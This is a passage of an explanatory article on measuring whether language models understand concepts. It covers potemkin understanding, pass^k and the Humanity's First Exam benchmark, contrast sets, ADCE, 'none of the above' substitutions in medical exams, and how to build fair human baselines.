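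The hints that the trained 4B model wrote also misled stronger models. Across seven benchmarks, GPT-5.1's score fell from 39.6% to 35.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4% to 73.2%. The largest drop was on a set of olympiad-level problems, where Gemini's score fell from 67.2% to 54.3%. A typical hint begins with a correct step and then makes an unjustified leap. Unlike an irrelevant detail, it gives the model bad advice about the solution itself.

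One example shows why averages matter more than single failures here. The problem asks how many whole numbers below 1,000 keep their value when read in the smallest base that allows their digits. The 271 numbers containing a 9 qualify because their smallest base is 10, and the numbers 1 to 8 also qualify, for a total of 279. The hint falsely suggests that only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2 qualify. In a failed attempt, the trained model rejected the hint but answered 271, leaving out the numbers 1 to 8. It might have made the same mistake without any hint.

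Other kinds of training also help somewhat. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen3 model for identifying the useful information in its chain of thought as well as for correct answers. Its score with hard negatives rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 31.5, so most of the gain didn't depend on the extra reward. But training the model to imitate worked examples lowered its score to 16.7.

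Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to list the quantities in a problem, mark which ones are distractors and connect the rest in a graph. A program then calculates the answer from the graph. This raised average accuracy across the original and altered problems from 55.7% to 69.4%. Qwen3 8B scored slightly higher, at 71.4%, but used almost nine times as many tokens. Even with the graphs, Gemma's accuracy fell by 12–14 points when the researchers added distractors. The program prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the model still has to decide which quantities matter.

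## Explaining a concept, applying it and doing so every time

Besides adding distractors to a question, researchers can keep the concept the same and change what they ask a model to do with it. A student who can explain what a haiku is should also be able to recognize one and write one, and should still be able to do so tomorrow. Language models can sometimes do only some of these things.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names the problem after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. In the paper's first example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But it then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it recognized that the rhyme was missing.

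### Why exams work for people

Mancoridis and colleagues argue as follows.

1. Nobody can check every possible use of a concept, so an exam covers only a few.
2. A few are enough for people, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of structured ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
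3. Examiners can therefore pick questions that only a person who has understood the concept will answer correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone.
4. A language model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, and a keystone chosen to catch human misunderstandings may miss these.
5. A model's good exam result is therefore evidence of understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

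To state this formally, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f : X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the texts it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people have, and F_l is the set that language models could have. A keystone is a minimal set S ⊆ X such that

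if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*. Any x that the model gets wrong is then a potemkin. An invented example shows how a model could pass where a confused person would fail.

| Text | Correct interpretation | Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Model with a strange misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
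| "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-7-5 poem about a frog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-8-5 poem about a frog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A 5-7-5 poem that contains the word "Tuesday" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any of the first three texts would reveal the person's mistake, but the model's mistake would show up only on the last, which no examiner would think to include.

Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are valid tests for models if the ways models can misunderstand a concept are the same as the ways people can (F_l = F_h). This condition is stronger than the argument needs. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way no person would and still fail the test. The test is invalid only if a model can pass it with a wrong interpretation, so strange errors count against it only when they come from models that did well on it.

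The definition is also strict. One wrong answer in X makes f differ from f\*, so a poet who once miscounts a syllable would not count as understanding haikus. A model that samples its tokens at random may accept a poem on one attempt and reject it on the next, in which case it has no single f. It is easier to treat understanding as a matter of degree, as the experiments do by measuring error rates.

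### Defining and using 32 concepts

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one, and they judged the 224 definitions themselves. The models got 94.2% right.

The researchers used a definition as the keystone. For each concept a model defined correctly, they tested how well it could use the concept in three tasks.

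- **Classifying:** the model decides whether an example fits the concept. For the biases, the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating:** the model writes an example under extra conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** the model changes an example so that it fits the concept, or no longer fits.

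The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong. Guessing on the classification task is right half the time, so the researchers double the share of wrong answers there to make a rate of 1 mean chance. The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of answers were wrong. The researchers didn't rescale the rates for the other two tasks.

| Model | Classifying, scaled rate | Classifying, wrong answers | Generating, wrong answers | Editing, wrong answers |
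|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

If a model's answers were all either reliably correct or random guesses, a scaled rate of 0.55 would mean that 55% of them were guesses. If the errors have another cause, the plain error rate is easier to interpret.

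### Would people do better?

The argument holds only if people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that, in their judgement, no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure human performance.

Some of the tasks look hard. In one kind of game theory question, the model has to fill a three-by-three table with players' payoffs, all different, so that a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal (nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Many students who can define Pareto optimality would need several tries. In the survey used to label the Reddit posts, one post is by a young man who worries because his girlfriend guards her phone. The question is whether he shows naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. The official answer was the majority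 view of three psychologists, and a reader who knew the definition could disagree with it.

Four of the literary techniques (the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet, slant rhyme and the anapest, a metrical foot) depend on how words sound, and a model that reads tokens doesn't hear words. It can learn about sound from text such as rhyming dictionaries, but it may define rhyme correctly and still be bad at rhyming, for much the same reason that a person deaf from birth might be.

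A definition is a doubtful keystone even for people, since Bob, the history student who memorized his chapter the night before, could recite one. Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a teacher might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. So they repeated the analysis with a harder keystone, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly, and found only a modest improvement on further questions. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions about it correctly, a strict standard that a model with 90% accuracy would meet only 35% of the time.

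The experiment is good evidence that the models defined the concepts much better than they used them, but weaker evidence that people don't show the same pattern.

### Does a model agree with itself?

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the person who believes a haiku's syllable pattern is 5-8-5, or it might have several conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

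The score is twice the share of disagreements, so 1 again means chance. The average was 0.22, or 11% disagreement. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so both contradicted themselves nearly a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04.

The researchers conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as incorrect ideas. This fits GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-R1, which almost never contradicted itself and still got more than half of its edits wrong. A model can also easily avoid contradicting itself by picking a textbook example every time, because it never has to judge a difficult case.

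A second automatic test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered them and then graded its answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those, because a model that marked every answer correct would otherwise look consistent. On average, 31% of the grades differed from the expected grade, or 0.62 on the doubled scale.

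Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model that wrongly approves its own mistake goes undetected. But a disagreement needs only one error in two steps. If a model gave wrong answers and wrong grades independently, each at a rate e, the two would disagree at a rate of

2e(1 − e)

and an error rate of about 19% in each step would be enough to produce 31%. In one of the paper's examples, Claude correctly identified second cousins and then wrote a new question, about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. Its answer, third cousins, was also correct. The error came when it graded that answer.

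The models also rank very differently on the two tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most in the first test but ranked first and third in the second test. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well in the first test but came last in the second. If both tests measured the coherence of a model's concepts, their results should have been more similar. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

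### Success on every attempt

The self-grading tests compare different tasks. A simpler way to look for inconsistency is to repeat one task. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, the probability that all k attempts are correct is

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one. A model that is right 90% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of 66%.

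As with pass@k, researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts are correct, the usual estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all possible choices of k attempts that contain no error. With 5 correct attempts out of 6, the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and this shortcut is too generous on average.

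pass^k suits someone who can't check the answers, or who needs a long series of steps to go right. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96–98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% per step, the chance of getting through without an error falls below one half at the 23rd step, provided that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way.

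### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that uses pass^k on easy questions (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions for experts. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that keep the logic but change the wording, the objects or the layout.

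One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. According to Rojas, 79 of the families include images and 57 are text only. Google has published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private to make contamination less likely.

The researchers wrote the original questions in May and June 2026. They tried each one four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. They also required that the question be easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The benchmark therefore collects surprising failures, and its scores aren't everyday error rates. But requiring at least one failure in 20 attempts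 was a fairly mild filter, since a question that every model got right 97% of the time would have had a 46% chance of passing.

A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five of the 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt, but their all-correct scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the top model as GPT-6.2 Astra, with 97.8% on a single attempt. On the all-correct measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

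A score of 92.4% on 136 families has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a lead of two or three points means little. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models had made significant progress on the benchmark in the previous six months. The company is offering prizes for new questions that current models get wrong.

Kelly and colleagues compare the all-correct score with an at-least-once score, on which the top five models all reached 100%. The difference, which they call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. Faisal describes the higher score as solving a family at least once. If that means one correct answer out of 16, a model that was right only a quarter of the time would succeed 99% of the time. The gap would then add little to the all-correct score, and it wouldn't show that a model could solve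 every question in the family.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. The best models scored higher. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors are surely not independent, so a fair comparison would need people to answer whole families of questions repeatedly.

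### When failures cluster

Suppose a model succeeds 99.5% of the time and its attempts are independent. The probability of 16 successes is

0.995¹⁶ ≈ 92.3%,

almost exactly Astra's all-correct score. It would be natural to conclude that Astra makes a careless slip about once in 200 answers. But Astra was right only 97.8% of the time on single attempts, and independent errors at that rate would give an all-correct score of about 70%. Its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

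| Pattern of failures | One attempt | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 99.5% success rate | 99.5% | 92.3% |
| Every question has a 97.8% success rate | 97.8% | 70% |
| 92.4% of families never fail, and the rest have a 71% success rate | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |

The first and third patterns have almost the same all-correct score but describe very different models. The first model could fail on any family, though it rarely does. The third never fails on about 126 families and fails often on the other 10. A user can trust the third model if their work resembles the 126, but will see it fail within a few attempts if their work resembles the 10. Astra's results are much closer to the third pattern, though the real boundary is probably less sharp.

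At a given single-attempt accuracy, a model's all-correct score is higher when its errors are clustered in fewer families. Two models with the same all-correct score may therefore have different error rates, because the errors of the less accurate model may be more clustered.

The all-correct score alone doesn't measure consistency either. A success rate of about 71% within a family of four questions could come from a model that gets each question right 71% of the time, or from one that always solves three and nearly always gives the same wrong answer to the fourth. The second model is more consistent, but both get hardly any credit for the family. Voting over several attempts would help only the first model.

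### Most of the errors are visual

Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of their wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Questions with images make up 58% of the benchmark, so the models were at least about twice as likely to answer these wrong as text-only questions.

A model that names the wrong colour for a letter in the neon sign may have fully understood the request and picked out the right letters, but misperceived one of them, as a person with poor eyesight might. Such errors matter a great deal if the model is meant to read charts or X-rays, but they are weak evidence of how well it understands text.

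Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the model's internal representation of the picture lacks the necessary detail, since further reasoning can't recover it.

The benchmark contains few questions about everyday situations described in words. Eight families test whether a model can follow rules for manipulating symbols, and 13 test whether it obeys instructions such as avoiding a certain format. Only four deal with common sense and basic physics, and only two with causes and hypothetical events. Some of these may include images. A model could fail all six and still score 95.6%.

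### Missing understanding or unreliable use?

Mancoridis and colleagues take inconsistency as a sign that something is wrong with a model's concepts. Kelly and colleagues leave open whether the model lacks an ability or has it but fails to use it every time.

The argument that models lack understanding starts from the idea that someone who has grasped a concept can use it in new ways. A model that defines strict dominance but can't then recognize it has shown only that it can define it. When a model gets some answers right and others wrong, the right ones may also be partly luck, especially if there are only two options.

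However, there is good evidence that models have information they fail to use. In Calderon and colleagues' study, models had encoded many facts that they couldn't recall directly, and in the SaliTrap requests, they could usually supply the fact they had ignored. If a model contains several competing mechanisms, its answer can be good or bad depending on which one determines the output. People can likewise misread a sentence whose grammar they already know, then correct themselves on a second look.

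GPT-4o's failed rhyme fits this explanation rather well. A person could easily explain a rhyme scheme, write a bad line in a hurry and admit that it doesn't rhyme, although Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give GPT-4o's combination of answers. Recognizing a rhyme is easier than finding one that also makes sense, and a model that answers without reasoning can't go back and change a word it has already written.

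Repeated attempts can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a model classifies examples of a concept with 72.5% accuracy, the average in the potemkin study. It might always get 45% of the examples right and guess the rest with even odds, or it might have a 27.5% chance of a slip on every example. One attempt per example can't distinguish these cases. Over four attempts, the first model would get 0.45 + 0.55/16 ≈ 48% of the examples right every time, and the second only 0.725⁴ ≈ 28%. Errors spread evenly over the examples are more likely to be slips, while errors that recur on the same examples point to something specific that the model can't do well, though this may be seeing, counting or recognising rhymes rather than understanding.

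If a model corrects its answer after reasoning for longer, without any new information, it already had what it needed. The gains that Kelly and colleagues found from extra reasoning on text and symbolic tasks therefore suggest that some of those failures came from applying concepts unreliably. In the older results, however, DeepSeek-R1 was no better than DeepSeek-V3 at generating examples and was worse at editing them, even though the two share a base model and only R1 was trained to reason. For some of those concepts, the models may have had little beyond the definition.

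## How to design a test that separates understanding from its substitutes

A model may answer a question correctly every time by recalling a stored answer or following a shortcut, so repeating the question can't show whether the model understands it. An evaluator needs questions on which understanding, recall and shortcuts lead to different answers. Evaluators can write such questions in several ways, each of which rules out some explanations of a high score but not others.

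| Design | Invented example | What it rules out | What it doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | A ferry leaves at *h* and takes *m* minutes. When does it arrive? | Stored answers to particular items | A rule that fits the template's wording |
| New or private items | A question about a report published last week | Stored answers to particular items | Shortcuts, and recall of the facts needed |
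| Contrast set | "He is allergic to nuts" becomes "His brother is allergic to nuts" | Cues that the edit leaves in place | Cues in the edited words |
| Invariance test | The patient's name changes | Dependence on the name | A program that always gives the same answer |
| Directional test | A hotel review gains the sentence "The sheets were filthy" | An answer that ignores the addition | A reaction to the word "filthy" alone |
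| Items written to fool a model | A person tries odd phrasings until the model slips | Shortcuts that the writers manage to expose | Shortcuts that nobody thinks of trying |

### Ruling out memorized answers

Templates like those in GSM-Symbolic let an evaluator change the numbers in a problem as often as necessary. Srivastava and colleagues did this for the competition problems in MATH. As Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, explain, they defined a "reasoning gap":

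gap = accuracy on the fixed problems − accuracy on the generated versions

If a model scores much higher on fixed problems than on versions with new numbers, that suggests it had memorized some of the fixed problems, provided that the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder. Equal scores don't show understanding, because all versions of a problem share the same wording and a crude rule may fit every one of them.

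Newly written items, such as those in GSM1k, avoid this because their wording is new too. Private items stay new for longer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used UNED-Access 2024, a set of 1,003 previously unpublished Spanish university-entrance questions. But testing a company's model over the internet sends the company the questions, so even a private set is useful for a limited time. Another option is to keep replacing the questions. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) do this in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark that evaluators can regenerate.

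A model can answer a newly written question from memory if it has already learned the fact, such as the capital of Peru.

### Ruling out shortcuts

A contrast set is a group of small edits to a test item, most of which change the right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give this pair:

- "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut."
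- "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression before she was picked as a NASA astronaut."

The task is to say which event came first. In the first sentence, NASA picked her before the normal progression, and in the second, NASA picked her after it. As with a Winograd pair, a cue in the wording the two sentences share would lead to the same answer both times.

Formally, a contrast set for an item x is a sample of edited items x′, with their right answers y′, from

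{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where d measures how different two items are and ε is a small limit. Gardner and colleagues don't calculate d. They leave it to experts to choose edits that are small but meaningful.

A model gets credit for a set of items only if it answers all of them correctly. One set pairs a photograph of two dogs with one true caption and three false ones. A program that always answers "false" would be right about three of the four captions but get no credit.

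Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for 10 datasets, and the models of the time scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original items. One person could write roughly 1,000 items in about a week. But these sets can only reveal failures. Nobody can write every possible edit, so a model may get a perfect score because its remaining shortcuts happened to work. For example, a model could get both sentences about Collins right by assuming that "before" means the events happened in the order mentioned. "Before she was picked as a NASA astronaut, Colonel Collins followed a normal progression" would expose that shortcut because it mentions the later event first.

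CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), helps evaluators think of such cases. It is a grid with language abilities, such as handling negation, on one side and types of test on the other. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes three types. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one behaviour. An invariance test alters the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and a directional test alters it in a way that should change the answer in a particular direction. The last two work best together, since a program that reacts to every alteration may pass many directional tests but will fail the invariance tests.

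In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' user studies, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A company team using CheckList also found new bugs in a commercial program it had already tested extensively.

### Letting people look for weaknesses

Evaluators can only write tests for shortcuts they have thought of. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers opened in 2020, instead asks people to write test items and shows them a model's answer at once. Each writer keeps trying until the model fails, and other people then check that the item is fair. The same basic method produced ANLI.

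Keeping only the questions that a model got wrong is a good way to discover weaknesses but a poor way to compare models. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of people's questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them and B scores 90%, although the models are equally good. If A's errors were random slips, A would score 90% on a second attempt at those questions.

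Gardner and colleagues therefore advise against watching a model's answers while writing a contrast set. They accept a few early trials to find out which kinds of edit are worth the effort, as long as the actual items are written separately.

### Changing the wording and the meaning separately

Many tests change the wording of a question and count how many right answers become wrong. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, point out that a model can be sensitive to wording and still depend on meaning, just as a person who understands a letter may misread it if the handwriting is bad. Researchers therefore have to estimate both the effect of wording and the effect of meaning.

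Han and colleagues call the core meaning of a question its deep structure and the way it is written its surface structure. This is a narrower idea than deep understanding, since the deep structure of "What is 50 times 20?" is just two numbers and an operation. They treat the question as affecting the answer along two paths:

question → meaning → answer

question → wording → answer

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method that divides a total effect among the paths that produce it. The researchers can't change a question's meaning while keeping its wording fixed, so they make two similar edits to questions the model has already answered correctly.

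| Original question | Edit that changes the meaning | Edit that keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What is 50 times 20? (1000) | What is [blank] times 20? (no answer) | What [blank] 50 times 20? (1000) |
| Reading a newspaper is a way to practise your what? (literacy) | Wrapping gifts in newspaper is a way to practise your what? (money) | Reading articles in a newspaper is a way to practise your what? (literacy) |

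They then calculate

ADCE = TE − AICE

The total effect (TE) is the share of answers that change after the first kind of edit. The approximated indirect causal effect (AICE) is the share that change after the second kind. Subtracting AICE from TE gives the approximated direct causal effect of meaning, which can range from −1 to 1.

Two models might each change 20% of their answers when only the wording changes. If the first changes 90% of its answers when the meaning changes, its ADCE is 0.7. If the second changes only 25%, its ADCE is 0.05. A test of wording alone would make them look equally fragile, but only the first model's answers depend much on what the question means.

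Questions whose answers change after both edits, or after neither, cancel out in the subtraction. ADCE is therefore the share of questions where only the edit to meaning changes the answer, minus the share where only the edit to wording does.

Han and colleagues tested 12 models from the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Claude families on multiplication, GSM8K, scrambled words, entailment and everyday knowledge. ADCE was positive for most models and generally rose with accuracy. It was zero for a network with random weights. The GPT and Claude models depended more on meaning than on wording, while the open Llama and Mistral models were more sensitive to wording, but less so as they got larger.

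ADCE also revealed a shortcut that accuracy did not. The researchers trained Llama 3 models to recognize toxic comments, using data in which toxicity was increasingly correlated with mentions of people's identity. Accuracy stayed high on comments that fitted this pattern, while ADCE fell.

But ADCE counts any change of answer as a response to meaning. A model that answers "400" to "What is [blank] times 20?" gets the same credit as one that points out the missing number. A high ADCE also doesn't rule out a shortcut based on an important word, because removing that word would stop the shortcut from working. Requiring the new answer to be correct, as a contrast set does, makes the test stricter. The two edits also don't alter the wording to exactly the same degree, and none of the 12 models is a reasoning model.

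### Removing the right answer from a medical exam

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reason through medical exam questions or recognize familiar answers. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the right answer.

1. The patient and the medical facts stay the same.
2. A model that reasons through the case should therefore do equally well on both versions.
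3. A model that matches patterns from its training data should do worse when the familiar answer is missing.

One test used 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Each question was altered so that the correct answer should be "None of the other answers." One clinician checked whether that answer was correct in each altered question, and 68 questions passed. Six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68, writing out their steps.

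| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 points |

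Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that doctors should use them only under supervision.

The paper's text gives the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o in a different order from its table. The figures above follow the table, as does The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The published margins of error also seem to be based on 74 questions, although the test had 68. For DeepSeek-R1, they run from 2.70% (2/74) to 18.92% (14/74). Neither problem changes the result that all six models did worse.

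### Understanding or a harder format?

There are good reasons to doubt the second step of the argument, which assumes that the altered questions are no harder for someone who understands the case.

Many medical questions ask for the "most appropriate" treatment, which invites the reader to pick the best option on the list. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models choose answers this way. A model could know the right treatment, not find it on the list, and choose the second best instead of "none of the above". Guides for exam writers warn about the same problem. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* calls "none of the above" problematic when the options are matters of judgement, and *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists it among the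 flaws that can make questions harder than intended.

People also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a study in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418, a loss of 32%. In their own tests of 28 models on MMLU, the typical loss was 30–50%. Adding the option as a wrong answer made little difference to the models. Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, found that it had no significant effect on people either. The paper also describes earlier research in which people avoided the option even when they could have recalled the answer without seeing any options.

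Some models' scores also show avoidance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues, who introduced the substitution that Bedi and colleagues used, found that it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU from 66% to 9%. This is far below chance, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. They attribute such scores to memorization, since "none of the others" is rarely the right answer in exams. But a well-informed student who had noticed this might avoid that option too.

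A better control is to ask the same questions without any options. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, did this with newer models, and these are their results on MedQA:

| Model | Usual four options | No options | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 90.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 88.5% | 58.1% |
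| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 83.1% | 41.7% |

The models lost 19–41 points when they had to reject three wrong answers and choose "None of the provided options", but at most about 4 points when they had to produce the answer themselves. Most of the larger drop therefore seems to come from the format, because models that had mainly been recognizing the right option would also have done badly when they had to produce the answer.

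This doesn't prove that the models reasoned, because MedQA is public and they may have remembered the answers to particular cases. The options contain cues too, since GPT-5-mini chose the right one 44% of the time without seeing the question. Language models also graded the open answers, and the reasoning models ran with limited reasoning effort.

Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option. Its accuracy when that option was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%, so it evidently hadn't learned many new facts. However, its accuracy when the option was offered but wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the improvement came from choosing the option more readily.

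An evaluator can separate these effects by including the option in some questions where it is right and some where it is wrong, then calculating the model's selectivity, as in the CORE-100 benchmark. Bedi and colleagues measured only how often the models chose the option when it was right.

Their study is good evidence that the models often failed to notice when every specific option was wrong. That is a serious weakness in a medical assistant, because a doctor might ask it to choose between two treatments when the patient needs neither. But the study is much weaker evidence that the models answered the original questions without reasoning.

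### Faulty items and small samples

Removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question can make another answer defensible. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes tempting because it is the previous stage. Tam and colleagues excluded questions like this, but they relied on GPT-4o to find most of them, and its judgments matched people's on only 72.4% of a sample.

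Automatic editing has similar risks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and checked the rephrased questions in Han and colleagues' study, but one item describes wrapping gifts in newspaper as a way to practise your "money", which few people would say.

The clinician who checked the 100 altered questions for Bedi and colleagues rejected 32, and a second clinician might have rejected others. If four of the remaining 68 were faulty, they could account for most of the six-question drop in DeepSeek-R1's score.

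The number of items a test needs depends on the size of the effect. When a model answers two versions of each question, let b be the share it gets right only in the original version and c the share it gets right only in the altered one. The drop is b − c, and the number of questions needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

The constant gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If a model loses 30% of the questions and gains 4%, about 32 questions are enough. If it loses 10% and gains 5%, the test needs about 460.

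Sixty-eight questions were plenty to detect the largest drops in Bedi and colleagues' table, but not the smallest. With an exact test, DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six questions is significant if it lost six and gained none (p = 0.03), but not if it lost seven and gained one (p = 0.07). The drops of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini differ by five questions, which is too few to rank the two models.

Several edits of the same passage, like several versions of one GSM-Symbolic template, don't count as independent questions.

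### How to collect a fair human baseline

A model's low score means little if qualified people would do no better. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* presents medical questions designed to catch readers who apply a familiar pattern too quickly. Physicians did much better on these questions than models such as o1, so people with the right training could answer them.

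The human baseline depends heavily on who takes the test, as the gap between crowd workers and linguists on HANS showed. Many crowd workers have never seen an entailment task, while models have often been trained on similar instructions and examples. The baseline should use doctors if the claim is about doctors' work, and ordinary readers if it is about ordinary reading, provided they have had the task explained and done a few practice questions.

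Little's experiments with trivia questions show several useful precautions. Little calculated in advance that 34–52 people would be enough to detect a moderate effect. One group saw half of the main questions with "none of the above" as an option and the other half without it, and a second group saw the reverse, so nobody answered two versions of the same question. A few extra questions had "none of the above" as the right answer, which stopped people from learning to ignore it. Little told people not to look anything up, and removed 7 of the 48 participants in the first experiment because they admitted doing so. An evaluator today should also ask participants whether they used a chatbot.

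The evaluator should give people and models the same text, instructions and practice examples, and score both by the same rules. If the models can use a calculator or search the web, the people should be able to as well. The evaluator should report individual scores and their spread as well as the average. A majority vote among five people is usually more accurate than one person's answer, so it isn't a fair comparison for a single attempt by a model.

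### A protocol for evaluators

Suppose someone claims that a model can tell from a patient's notes whether the antibiotic amoxicillin is likely to cause an allergic reaction. An evaluator could test this as follows.

1. Write down the claim and the results that would count against it. Decide which patients, kinds of notes and level of accuracy it covers.
2. List the other ways to get a high score. The model might have memorized the cases, react to the word "hives", or call the drug unsafe every time.
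3. Write new cases and keep them private. Use varied wording, so that no single phrase gives the answer away. One case might say, "Mr Hale came out in hives an hour after taking amoxicillin."
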